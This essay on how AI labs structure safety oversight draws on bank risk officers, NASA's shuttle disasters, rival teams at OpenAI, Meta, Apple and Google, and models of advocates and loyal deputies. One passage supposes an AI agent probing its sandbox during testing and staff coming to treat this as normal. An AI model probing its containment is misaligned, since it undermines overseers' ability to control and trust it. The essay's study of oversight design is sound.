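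Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it, meaning their shares lost less on the worst trading days. They also had a smaller proportion of bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year predicted lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks may appoint powerful risk officers and also lend carefully, without the officers making any difference. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing banks with themselves over time, which rules out explanations based on a bank's permanent character. But a bank's character can change, and the comparison doesn't rule that out as an explanation. For example, a new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer and cut dangerous lending in the same year.

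*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared up to 372 US banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had less negative share returns and a higher return on equity than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Common measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had either no significant relation to performance or a negative one.

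This result gives some support to a separate reporting line. But it compares different banks in a single crisis, so it is more open to the objection about cautious banks. A board that insists on hearing directly from the risk officer probably asks harder questions about other things too.

The two studies support slightly different reforms. Much of Ellul and Yerramilli's score reflects status, and a lab could give its head of safety the same pay and rank as its head of research without making the position independent. The study by Aebi and his co-authors supports having the head of safety report to the board.

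Effects on share returns can't be converted into changes in the probability of an AI accident, so only the direction of these findings could apply to labs. Even the direction may not apply, because a bank's risk officer protects shareholders from losses, which directors already want, while a lab's head of safety may ask shareholders to give up profit to protect the public. Reporting to the board helps less with such requests unless the directors have a duty to the public, as OpenAI's do on safety questions.

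### Challenger and Columbia

NASA reformed its safety staff between two disasters. In the first, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

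The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, titled a chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". It noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that evening's discussion. It also found that two of NASA's centres had put their safety offices under the supervision of the organisations those offices were meant to check. The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA set one up the same year.

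The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records, came to doubt that better-placed inspectors would have stopped the Challenger launch, so the case may support independence less strongly than it appears to. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that the managers had not broken NASA's rules. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, found a reason to consider it acceptable, and flew again, so the next damaged ring looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it took place openly, in meetings and documents that followed the official procedure.

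Vaughan's explanation has to account for the engineers who objected the night before the launch, since they evidently did not find everything normal. She answers that NASA's norms also governed what counted as a good argument. The engineers had a strong suspicion but incomplete data, and after years of successful flights they had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

If Vaughan is right, independence has a limit that the argument about promotions doesn't cover. Reviewers with a separate boss may still have the same training as everyone else, read the same reports and remember the same successes. Suppose Tarn's researchers and reviewers have all come to see half of its serious flaws as normal. Even a reviewer with perfect access and no fear of her manager will not raise those flaws, and the 64% in the earlier example drops to 32%. OpenAI's model tests could produce the same habit. Staff would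 be alarmed the first time an agent probed its sandbox, but after a hundred harmless attempts they might only note it in a weekly report.

Vaughan's earlier article, *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), also examined NASA's safety bodies. The units inside the agency had access to information but depended on NASA for money and staff. An outside advisory panel had more freedom but relied on NASA for information. Neither arrangement protected the crew, which is a reason to doubt that either is enough by itself.

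The second disaster came on 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers treated it mainly as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not try to get them.

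By then NASA had had an independent safety office at headquarters for more than 16 years, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff had been largely silent during the mission. The shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work, and the staff depended on it for evidence because they lacked the means to do detailed analyses of their own.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. This authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This was a direct response to the foam, because it would let people outside the programme classify a problem as an anomaly even after the programme had grown used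 to it.

NASA carried out this recommendation by giving the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists at the agency's centres. In 2006 NASA loosened the arrangement by moving the authority into the centres' own engineering organisations. These were still separate from the shuttle programme, but they were closer to the people whose work they judged than the board had envisaged.

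The review before a launch of the shuttle Discovery the same year was a good test of what the reforms had achieved. Both the chief engineer and the head of safety recorded a "no-go" because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

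One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 1% chance of disaster usually succeeds. But the decision process was a great improvement on 1986. Although the safety officials still had no veto, they were at the meeting and put their objection on record, so Griffin had to overrule them knowingly.

### Designs that combine the two

A lab could keep its safety staff inside research but have a safety executive outside research decide their pay, promotion and dismissal. This would relieve most of the pressure on individual evaluators, who would still attend planning meetings and use the same tools as researchers. It would work less well if researchers stopped inviting them to meetings, so the lab's rules would have to guarantee their right to attend.

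A lab could also separate the people who build safeguards from those who judge them. Those who build sandboxes, filters and monitoring need to be close to research, and they lose little by being part of it because their work lets the lab continue safely. A much smaller group would test the safeguards and write the assessment for the Safety Advisory Group or its equivalent. At OpenAI, this could leave most of Jain's staff where they are. It would also settle the most important part of the Preparedness dispute, because one identifiable group would be responsible for the whole assessment.

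The Columbia board's idea about waivers would also fit labs quite well. Suppose a lab has a rule that no model in training may reach the internet. Researchers would follow the rule and could propose exceptions, but only someone outside research could approve them. This arrangement needs few people and doesn't slow down work that meets the requirements, but it covers only dangers that somebody has already written a requirement for.

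Under rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014, the chief risk officer of a large US bank must report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the bank must set the officer's pay in a way that supports an objective assessment of risk. This arrangement keeps the officer close enough to management to know its plans, while allowing the officer to go to the directors without seeming disloyal. A lab could do something similar by giving its board's safety committee a say in appointing, paying and removing the head of safety.

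Evidence from banks and NASA suggests that the most promising combination for a lab is builders integrated into research, a small assessment group with guaranteed access and its own budget, and a head of safety whom executives cannot remove without the committee's consent. The budget should include computing power, because an assessment group that has to ask research for chips is in much the same position as the NASA safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme.

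None of these designs does much about shared habits of thought. Bringing in people from other industries, as Robinson proposed, might help until they get used to the place too. Rotation would bring in newcomers who still find the familiar problems strange, but it would also move people out just as they come to understand the systems. Outside assessors have a similar advantage to newcomers, provided they see enough. A lab could also write down in advance which test results would count as alarming, and require someone outside research to approve any later change to the list. Staff might still come to regard a bad result as normal, but they couldn't take it off the list without that approval.

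## What counts as a parallel team

An executive who is unhappy with a team can change who it reports to, as OpenAI did with its safety staff in 2026, or leave it in place and build a second one. A parallel team is a unit whose remit overlaps an existing unit's and that has a separate line to an executive who chose its head and gives it preferred access. Employees who dislike a new group may call it parallel when it is only new, so the term needs criteria that can rule a group out.

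### Four tests

At Tarn, the invented lab, an evaluation team under the head of research tests new models for dangerous capabilities. The chief executive hires Oren, who worked for him at his last company, to run a "model assurance group" of eight people. Oren reports to the chief executive. His group also tests new models for dangerous capabilities and gets each one two days before the evaluation team does.

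Oren's group meets all four tests: an overlapping remit, a separate reporting line, a head chosen for personal trust, and preferred access to information or resources. If the group tested only Tarn's office software, it would be favoured but not parallel. The head of evaluation could settle any dispute between the two groups herself if Oren reported to her. If the chief executive had chosen a stranger with a better record, he might have wanted competition between the teams, but he would have had no special reason to believe one over the other.

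Some of the tests are much easier to check than others. Announcements usually reveal the reporting line. Overlap is visible if both teams have worked on the same task, and job advertisements give weaker evidence of it. Labs rarely publish the records that would show access, such as chip allocations, meeting invitations and the dates on which each team received a model. Trust is the hardest to establish. Having worked together before is poor evidence, since executives often hire people they know. Better evidence would be that the chief executive skipped the usual hiring process, or repeatedly took Oren's word over the evaluation team's without looking at the results.

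All this can change within months, so a claim that a team is parallel should include the date it applies to. Two teams may share 5% of their work in March and most of it by September.

None of the tests depends on motive, and an organisation chart is poor evidence of it. The chart would look the same whether Tarn's chief executive wanted flattering results, thought the evaluation team was slow, or wanted a second team in case the first failed. If two teams work independently on a problem and each has a 30% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%.

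### Arrangements that look similar

A red team attacks a system or a plan to find its weaknesses. It often reports to someone senior and sees things that other staff don't, but it does a different job from the team whose work it attacks. It starts to become a parallel team if it also issues its own verdict on whether a model is safe to release while another team is responsible for that verdict.

A separate innovation unit builds something that the main business doesn't. The aircraft maker Lockheed set up its Skunk Works in 1943 to design a jet fighter quickly, outside the company's normal procedures. Such units usually have a trusted head and generous resources, as parallel teams do, so the remit distinguishes the two. A lab's innovation unit becomes a parallel team when it starts training the next version of the main model.

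A task force borrows people for a limited job with an end date, and their usual managers still decide their pay. If the task force still exists two years later and has hired its own staff, it is a task force only in name.

Two teams can also overlap for a few weeks because one is taking over from the other. The newer team is then a successor. In a plain reorganisation, people get a new boss or new colleagues, but nobody else is given the same job. OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams under Mia Glaese was a reorganisation in this sense.

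### Loyalty to a person, a mission or a profession

The test about trust raises the question of what a team's members are loyal to. People loyal to a person support what that person decides and may follow them to another employer. People loyal to a mission support whichever leader or company seems most likely to achieve it. People loyal to a profession keep to standards they share with colleagues elsewhere, for example by refusing to sign a test report that omits a bad result.

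These people usually behave alike, so an observer can tell them apart only when their loyalties conflict. Suppose Tarn's head of safety leaves for a rival with much weaker safety rules. Staff who follow her are probably loyal to her, while those who stay because of the rival's weaker rules care more about the mission. If she had instead stayed and asked for a softer report on a dangerous model, staff loyal to their profession would have refused, even if they liked her and thought the release would help the mission.

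Professional loyalty is hard to observe at AI labs because evaluators have no licensing body. An evaluator who approves an unsafe model risks only a job and a reputation, not the right to practise, which a structural engineer can lose for approving an unsafe bridge. The engineers who advised against launching Challenger are a better example of professional loyalty than anything yet documented at a lab.

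The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 produced some direct evidence of loyalty to a mission. Ilya Sutskever, who was the company's chief scientist during the crisis, described it under oath on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Sam Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors, answered to the effect that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought this was definitely not such a case.

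Toner's answer separated the mission from the company very clearly. But the executives also appealed to the mission, as almost anyone at OpenAI would, so a person's willingness to give something up for the mission is more informative than their appeals to it.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about her connections. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Holden Karnofsky helped to build. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's link to the organisation. These connections are weak evidence of personal loyalty, because a director who cared only about safety might also have preferred Anthropic's leaders.

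The employees' letter threatening to follow Altman is just as ambiguous, because personal loyalty is only one of the motives that could explain it.

### Sutskever and Pachocki at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2023, Altman promoted a researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to research director while Sutskever was still chief scientist. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the promotion upset Sutskever. He told other directors that it fitted a pattern in which Altman set employees against one another, or promised responsibilities and resources to two executives at once.

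Sutskever similarly accused Altman of "pitting his execs against one another" in the 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors. Part of the memo dealt with Pachocki. When OpenAI's lawyer asked how Altman had allegedly lied in that episode, Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

Sutskever heard first-hand what Altman told him, though presumably not what Altman told Pachocki. Much of the rest of the memo is weaker evidence. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. His claim that Altman had caused similar trouble at Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, also came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever now says that second-hand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further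 investigation".

Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony supports the general complaint about how Altman managed people, but not the specific one about Pachocki.

Of the four tests, this evidence is most relevant to overlap. A chief scientist and a research director who hear different things from the chief executive can easily both believe that they set the direction of research. Altman also chose Pachocki for the job. The evidence is less clear on whether he trusted Pachocki personally or only rated his work highly, and on which man's projects got more chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman moved computing power between teams with little warning, but those moves could have favoured either man.

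There may also be an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI just needed someone to run the rest of its research. Sutskever had begun to spend half his time on AI safety, according to Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, and in July 2023 he became joint head of Superalignment. Altman has described his way of running the company as "dynamic", and he sometimes gave people leadership roles temporarily before hiring someone else.

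By mid-2023, Sutskever felt that Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound safety decisions less likely, according to sources in an account that Slashdot reposted. If he was right, the dispute over research affected safety even though neither man's research job was a safety post.

Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist when Sutskever left in May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). This was a succession, and Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, not because Pachocki had displaced him. Only the arrangement in the months before the board crisis could count as a parallel team, and it partly meets the tests.

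### Meta and Apple

Meta is a clearer example of a chief executive building a team around people he picked himself. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Meta had just paid about $14 billion for 49% of Wang's data-labelling company, Scale AI. Within the new organisation, a small group called TBD Lab took charge of the most advanced models. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's older research lab, FAIR, later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people behind the company's previous model, Llama 4. LeCun had been in a position to know, though he was by then starting his own company and had long disagreed with Meta about how to build AI.

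In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

The reporting line fits the definition less well. Superintelligence Labs included the older groups from the beginning, so FAIR and TBD Lab both reported to Wang. The overlap was also short, because Meta dissolved the older model-building group in August, less than two months after the announcement. Meta's case therefore partly meets the definition, and from August TBD Lab looks more like a successor than a parallel team.

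At Apple, the newer team belonged to a division head instead of the chief executive. John Giannandrea ran the central AI and machine-learning group and reported to Tim Cook. The Information reported in April 2025 that Craig Federighi, who ran software and also reported to Cook, had built his own AI team of hundreds of engineers under one of his deputies. The two groups did overlapping work under different executives and, according to the report, distrusted each other.

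But the same report described software engineers who resented the central group's higher pay and faster promotions. If the report is right, the central group, which was the older team, had better access, at least to money. Federighi presumably trusted his deputy, but that is not evidence that the deputy got the job because of personal trust. In March 2025 Cook moved Siri, Apple's voice assistant, from Giannandrea's group to Federighi's organisation, which removed much of the overlap. Apple's case also partly meets the definition.

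### Google's responsible-AI centre

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, which included the Ethical AI team and several others. A day later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of breaking its rules on confidential documents.

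The Ethical AI team now reported to Croak, who reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. This was a reorganisation rather than the creation of a parallel team, because the centre sat above the Ethical AI team and one person could settle any overlap between them.

Members of the Ethical AI team complained that they had learned of the change from the press. This is decent evidence that nobody consulted them, but it doesn't show what Google's executives wanted. Croak said that the field had become polarised and that she hoped for more diplomatic conversations. Her remarks fit both a critic's view that Google planned to quieten a difficult team and a supporter's view that it was trying to repair one. The evidence here doesn't prove that Google created a parallel team, and Google could have weakened the Ethical AI team's position without one.

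### The circle around Dario Amodei

Before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela was its vice president of safety and policy. Both left OpenAI in 2020, as Drew noted in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, and several colleagues went with them.

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, traces the split to Amodei's disagreement with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Because Amodei took it very seriously, he saw some of Altman's habits, such as telling people what they wanted to hear and being secretive about a deal with Microsoft, as dangerous and not just annoying. Amodei has publicly denied that he left because of the Microsoft deal.

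*22nd November 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes a New York Times report, based on three sources, that a group of researchers, including the scientist who went on to form Anthropic, asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out and left after they failed.

In his memo, Sutskever alleged that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Greg Brockman fired, and he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that the conditions seemed unfair to him and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he admitted that he did not know exactly what they were. He also alleged in the memo, based on what Murati had told him, that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against her.

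The Amodei circle fits the definition badly. A chief executive creates a parallel team and trusts its head, whereas this group formed around a shared belief and distrusted the chief executive. If Altman had accepted the conditions described in the memo, research would have had one head instead of several rivals. "Faction" is a better word for people inside existing units who act together to change who is in charge. Still, an executive who won't choose between two people can cause some of the same confusion, because both may go on thinking the job is theirs, though the case is unproven.

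It is also hard to separate the members' loyalty to Amodei from their loyalty to the mission. They followed him to a new company, but they also shared his view of the danger. Hao connects many early members of what she calls OpenAI's "Safety clan" with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with explicit calculations, how to do the most good. In her account, its adherents in Silicon Valley largely worked with, lived with and dated one another. In a network like that, the same action usually serves both friends and mission, and an outsider learns which loyalty is stronger only when the friends fall out. Hao's view of the movement is harsh, and her general description of its social life is not evidence about any particular founder of Anthropic.

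She also points out that several of OpenAI's commercial successes began as safety projects, including work on scaling laws (regular patterns in how models improve as they grow), code generation, and training models with human feedback. The researchers doing this work were committed to safety, but they were also building the product. Anyone who compared the units' remits by their names would have missed how much the safety work overlapped with the rest of research.

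### How the cases compare

| Case | Overlapping remit | Separate line | Head chosen for trust | Preferred access | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Pachocki, OpenAI | Alleged | Unclear | Altman chose him, but the reason is unclear | Unclear | Partly met |
| Superintelligence Labs, Meta | Yes, briefly | No | Probably | Yes | Partly met |
| Software AI group, Apple | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful | Partly met |
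| Responsible-AI centre, Google | Yes, but it absorbed the older team | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unproven |
| Amodei's circle, OpenAI | Yes, within research | No sign of one | No | Unclear | Unproven |

No case clearly meets all four tests, partly because outsiders seldom see chip allocations or learn why an executive trusts someone. A real parallel team could therefore look to them much like the Apple or Pachocki case.

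Two of the five cases, Google's and Amodei's circle, clearly involve safety or policy staff. Amodei's circle included Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. The Pachocki case involves safety indirectly, because Sutskever was dividing his time between safety and other research. Meta's and Apple's were contests between line units. There is no good evidence in any of the five that an executive set up a second safety team to bypass the first, so anyone who expects labs to do this is extrapolating from fights over research and products.

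### Ngo's argument about the safety community

Others may also suspect safety staff of collecting power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. He worked at OpenAI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. His definition, like the tests for a parallel team, does not depend on motives. He stressed that the people involved need not be selfish and that their strategies might be right.

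Ngo's examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, keeping research or model weights secret, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. All advocacy groups do some of this. He thought the safety community did more of it than most because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short, and focus on recruiting elites who share their motives. If someone believes the world will act too late, gaining power can look like the obvious first step.

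Ngo then argued that the world resists people who seem to be gathering power, whatever reasons they give. He cited attacks on billionaire funding and on decisions not to release models, press stories with a conspiratorial angle, and the rise of a movement for faster, open AI development. He thought this resistance was sensible because people who take power often invent good reasons for it afterward. Outsiders who can't check motives can at least look at who ends up with more control.

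He also expected the contests to get harder to win, because more people who are very good at power struggles would join in as awareness grew of how much control over AI matters. He therefore advised the community to work more on legitimacy, such as by informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power. He also wanted the community to focus more on whether decision-makers are competent and less on whether they already worry about AI.

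If this argument holds inside a lab, an evaluation team that hires only from its own social circle will look like a faction to the researchers it checks, even if every hire is excellent. The team would do better to recruit some people the researchers already respect.

Several commenters objected that Ngo worked for a company that was itself seeking enormous power, and that much of what he called power-seeking consisted of attempts to stop it. He replied that people already take it for granted that companies seek power. The objection is fair about whose power deserves the most attention, but it doesn't undermine his prediction, because a group can provoke a backlash even when its opponents are more powerful.

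Another commenter doubted the comparison with other movements and asked whether anyone had shown that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less power. Ngo conceded that he wasn't sure. The comparison is the weakest part of his case, since nobody seems to have measured it. But his advice doesn't depend on it, because a movement can provoke resistance even if others seek just as much power.

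The most important reply for labs is that there is no single community. People at some safety organisations said they had separate aims, opposed one another's plans, and in one case could not get money from the field's largest funder. Ngo compared them to Episcopalians who insist they have nothing to do with Baptists. He thought the similarities matter more from a distance, and he wanted to judge whether the groups form one community by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share.

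A stricter standard makes sense inside a company because a group has power as a group only if its members act together. By that standard, Amodei's circle was a faction, since its members went to the board and then left to found a company. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 were not a faction if Daniel Kokotajlo is right that they gave up one by one.

Commenters also argued that asking a government to restrict AI is not a grab for power, because the person asking gains almost no power. Ngo answered that many proposed rules would let people from the safety community judge which models a company may build. He has a point, but any rule that requires expert judgment gives power to some group of experts. The usual alternative at a lab is to leave the decision to the executives who want the model.

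## What research predicts about parallel teams and loyalty

None of the cases at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple clearly met every test for a parallel team, so we can't tell from them what such teams usually do. Researchers have studied rival advisers, favoured units and loyal deputies in courts, governments, armies and ordinary companies for much longer than they have at AI labs. Some of their work suggests that an executive will make better decisions with two competing teams than with one.

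### Two partisans instead of one investigator

A court hears a lawyer for each side, although it could use one neutral investigator instead. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, used a mathematical model to explain why partisans can be the better choice. They assume that the decision-maker can't see how hard an investigator has searched, and can only tie the reward to the decision itself. This undermines a neutral investigator's incentive to search for evidence on both sides, because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other, and the decision is then the same as if the investigator had found nothing.

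Suppose Tarn, the invented lab, has to decide whether to tighten a chatbot's filter, loosen it or leave it alone. One search might turn up dangerous answers that got through, and another might turn up harmless requests that the filter blocked. Each search takes the investigator 1 unit of effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. If only one kind of evidence turns up, Tarn changes the filter and pays a bonus. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, Tarn leaves the filter alone and pays nothing.

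A neutral investigator who makes one search gets the bonus 40% of the time. If he plans both searches and reports everything he finds, he gets it when exactly one succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The extra search raises his chances by only 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 12.5 to make it worth the effort. Tarn then pays an average of 6 for work that cost the investigator 2. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the extra one wouldn't raise his chances of getting the bonus, so no bonus would make it worth the effort.

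Tarn could instead hire two partisans, paying one to find evidence for a tighter filter and the other to find evidence for a looser one. Each wins if his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 is now enough, and Tarn pays 2 on average for the two searches. The partisans also check each other. One who finds evidence against his own side will want to hide it, but Tarn is paying his opponent to look for it.

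*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to rewards that depend on the information itself, and again concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. Labs would struggle to pay safety staff for accurate warnings, though, because the dangers may be years away or never happen. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* covers advisers who are hard to pay in this way and who investigate because they want to influence the outcome. An executive who takes their evidence seriously in effect rewards them for finding it.

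The benefits of having advocates depend on assigning the teams opposite sides and on a decision-maker who is open to both. At Tarn, the chief executive set up Oren's group to test the same models for the same dangers as the evaluation team, so neither is assigned to argue against the other. To get those benefits, he would have to ask one team for the best case for releasing a model and the other for the best case against it. If he already trusts one team much more, the other has little chance of persuading him, however good its evidence, and so has little reason to look for any.

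### Separate units for new products

Research on innovation also seems to favour separate teams. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) examines 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries. Companies ran seven of these projects inside their existing departments. Nine went to cross-functional teams, which worked within the company but outside its management hierarchy, and four went to unsupported teams, which worked outside both the established organisation and its hierarchy. The other 15 had what O'Reilly and Tushman call an ambidextrous design, a separate unit with its own staff and culture whose leaders were closely tied into senior management.

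More than 90% of the ambidextrous projects achieved their goals, compared with only a quarter of those inside existing departments and none of the 13 others. Eight projects switched to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them then did much better. Three switched away from it, and two of those did much worse.

A new unit needs its own habits, but it also needs money, skills and customers from the old business, and only senior managers can make the old business share them. In 1995 Tom Curley, the publisher of USA Today, chose Lorraine Cichowski, one of the newspaper's managers, to start its website. She hired outsiders, put them on a different floor and ran the unit with great freedom. She also sat on Curley's executive team, but the other executives saw her unit as a competitor and shared very little with it. The website ran short of cash and lost talented staff.

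Cichowski wanted to separate the website from the newspaper completely. Curley decided it needed closer ties to the newspaper, and replaced her in 2000. The heads of the newspaper, the website and a new television operation began to hold daily editorial meetings, and executives received bonuses based on the results of all three. As part of the change, Curley dismissed 40% of his executive team.

A chief executive's backing had not been enough to get Cichowski's colleagues to cooperate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* describes the same problem in many research and business-development groups, which failed to get their ideas accepted because they had too few links to the core business.

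The success rates are less impressive than they look because the sample was only thirty-five projects, and companies may have given the most promising ones the most support from senior managers. O'Reilly and Tushman also report that ordinary departments did as well as ambidextrous units when the innovation was a direct substitute for an existing product. A parallel team by definition overlaps with an existing one, so a second evaluation team is closer to a substitute than to a new business. The 90% figure is therefore poor evidence that Tarn needs Oren's group.

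### Why an insecure ruler prefers a loyal deputy

An executive may also want a second team for reasons that have little to do with its work. In *Dictators and their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) modelled a ruler who chooses a deputy knowing that a plotter may later try to recruit that deputy. An able deputy can better judge which plotters will win, so he betrays the ruler when betrayal is most likely to succeed. A less able deputy can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he usually does best by staying loyal.

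To illustrate the deputy's choice with invented numbers, suppose 30% of plotters are strong and 70% are weak. With the deputy's help, strong plotters succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 10%. A deputy who joins a plot gets 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while one who stays loyal gets 50.

The able deputy can tell strong plotters from weak ones. He joins the strong ones, because he expects joining to be worth 90, and refuses the weak ones, because he expects it to be worth only 10. The less able deputy knows only the average chance that a plot succeeds, which is 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Joining is therefore worth 34 to him, less than loyalty is, so he always stays loyal.

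Suppose also that strong plotters succeed 20% of the time without the deputy, and weak ones never do. The ruler then falls 27% of the time with the able deputy but only 6% of the time with the less able one. If staying in power is worth 120 to him with the able deputy and 100 with the less able one, he expects 87.6 from the able deputy (0.73 × 120) and 94 from the less able one (0.94 × 100), so he hires the less able one. If only 5% of plotters were strong, the ruler would be more secure. He would then expect 114.6 from the able deputy and 99 from the less able one, and would hire the able one.

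The ruler could try to buy the able deputy's loyalty, but would have to offer more than 90. Threats have a weakness too, because only a ruler who survives the plot can punish the traitor.

The political scientist Gehlbach describes this as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. One of the model's two authors called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013), good for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

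*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* gives a different reason to fear able subordinates. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so instead of staging a coup, it can let protesters or rebels bring down the ruler and then serve whoever comes next. The equivalent at a lab would be an excellent head of research who expects to keep her job under any chief executive, and so stays out of a fight over whether to dismiss the current one.

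Both accounts predict that executives who fear for their jobs will care more about loyalty when they choose the head of a second team. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have voting control, so they have less reason to prioritize loyalty than a chief executive whose directors could realistically remove him. Outsiders can observe an executive's job security more easily than his feelings about a colleague.

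### Presidents and their appointees

Moe (1985), in *The Politicized Presidency*, argued that the public expects far more of American presidents than they have the power to deliver. Presidents can't dismiss most of the people who work for them. They also can't easily redesign government agencies, because Congress created the agencies and has its own interests in them. But they can choose many of the agencies' leaders and decide whose advice to take. Presidents therefore politicise the agencies by appointing loyal people to run them, and centralise by moving decisions into the White House.

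Moe thought any president would do this, because the pressure comes from the job rather than the president's character. He argued that presidents need experts who respond to their wishes, and disagreed with people who wanted presidents to rely on neutral experts.

A lab's chief executive is under similar pressure but has more control. He can replace a team's head or change its reporting line, as OpenAI did with its safety staff, so he has less need to build a second team. Moe's argument therefore suggests that parallel teams will be rarer and shorter-lived in companies than in governments. Consistent with this, Meta dissolved its older model-building group within two months of announcing the new organisation. A well-known safety team may be an exception, because closing one brings bad publicity, and an executive who wants to avoid that could keep the team but ignore its advice.

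Loyal managers may perform worse. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared the grades given to several hundred federal programmes under George W. Bush and found that those run by political appointees got lower grades than those run by career civil servants. Bush's own budget office gave the grades, so bias against his appointees is an unlikely explanation.

Lewis also found that the appointees had more education and more varied careers, including more management experience outside government, but none of this was linked to better grades. Career managers had spent longer in the agency and stayed longer in the job, and both were linked to better grades. A president may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, which would exaggerate the difference in grades. Lewis took account of many differences among programmes, but a comparison like his can't rule this out.

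At a lab, this would count against a trusted outsider who takes over evaluations without knowing the systems. Long experience may matter less there than in a government agency, because the models change every few months. But someone who has watched several models misbehave in testing still knows things that a newcomer will need time to learn.

### Politics in eight computer firms

In *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988) studied firms much more like an AI lab. They interviewed the top executives of eight firms in the microcomputer industry, where technology and competitors were changing very fast. They defined politics as covert ways of gaining influence, such as forming alliances, lobbying colleagues in private and withholding information.

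"Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments" reports more politics in firms where the chief executive held most of the power. Executives who could not influence him openly tried to do it behind the scenes. Disagreement alone did not cause the politics, since executives in less centralised firms also disagreed but argued in the open. Executives also formed stable alliances. They kept going back to colleagues of a similar age or background, or with nearby offices, rather than choosing new partners for each issue.

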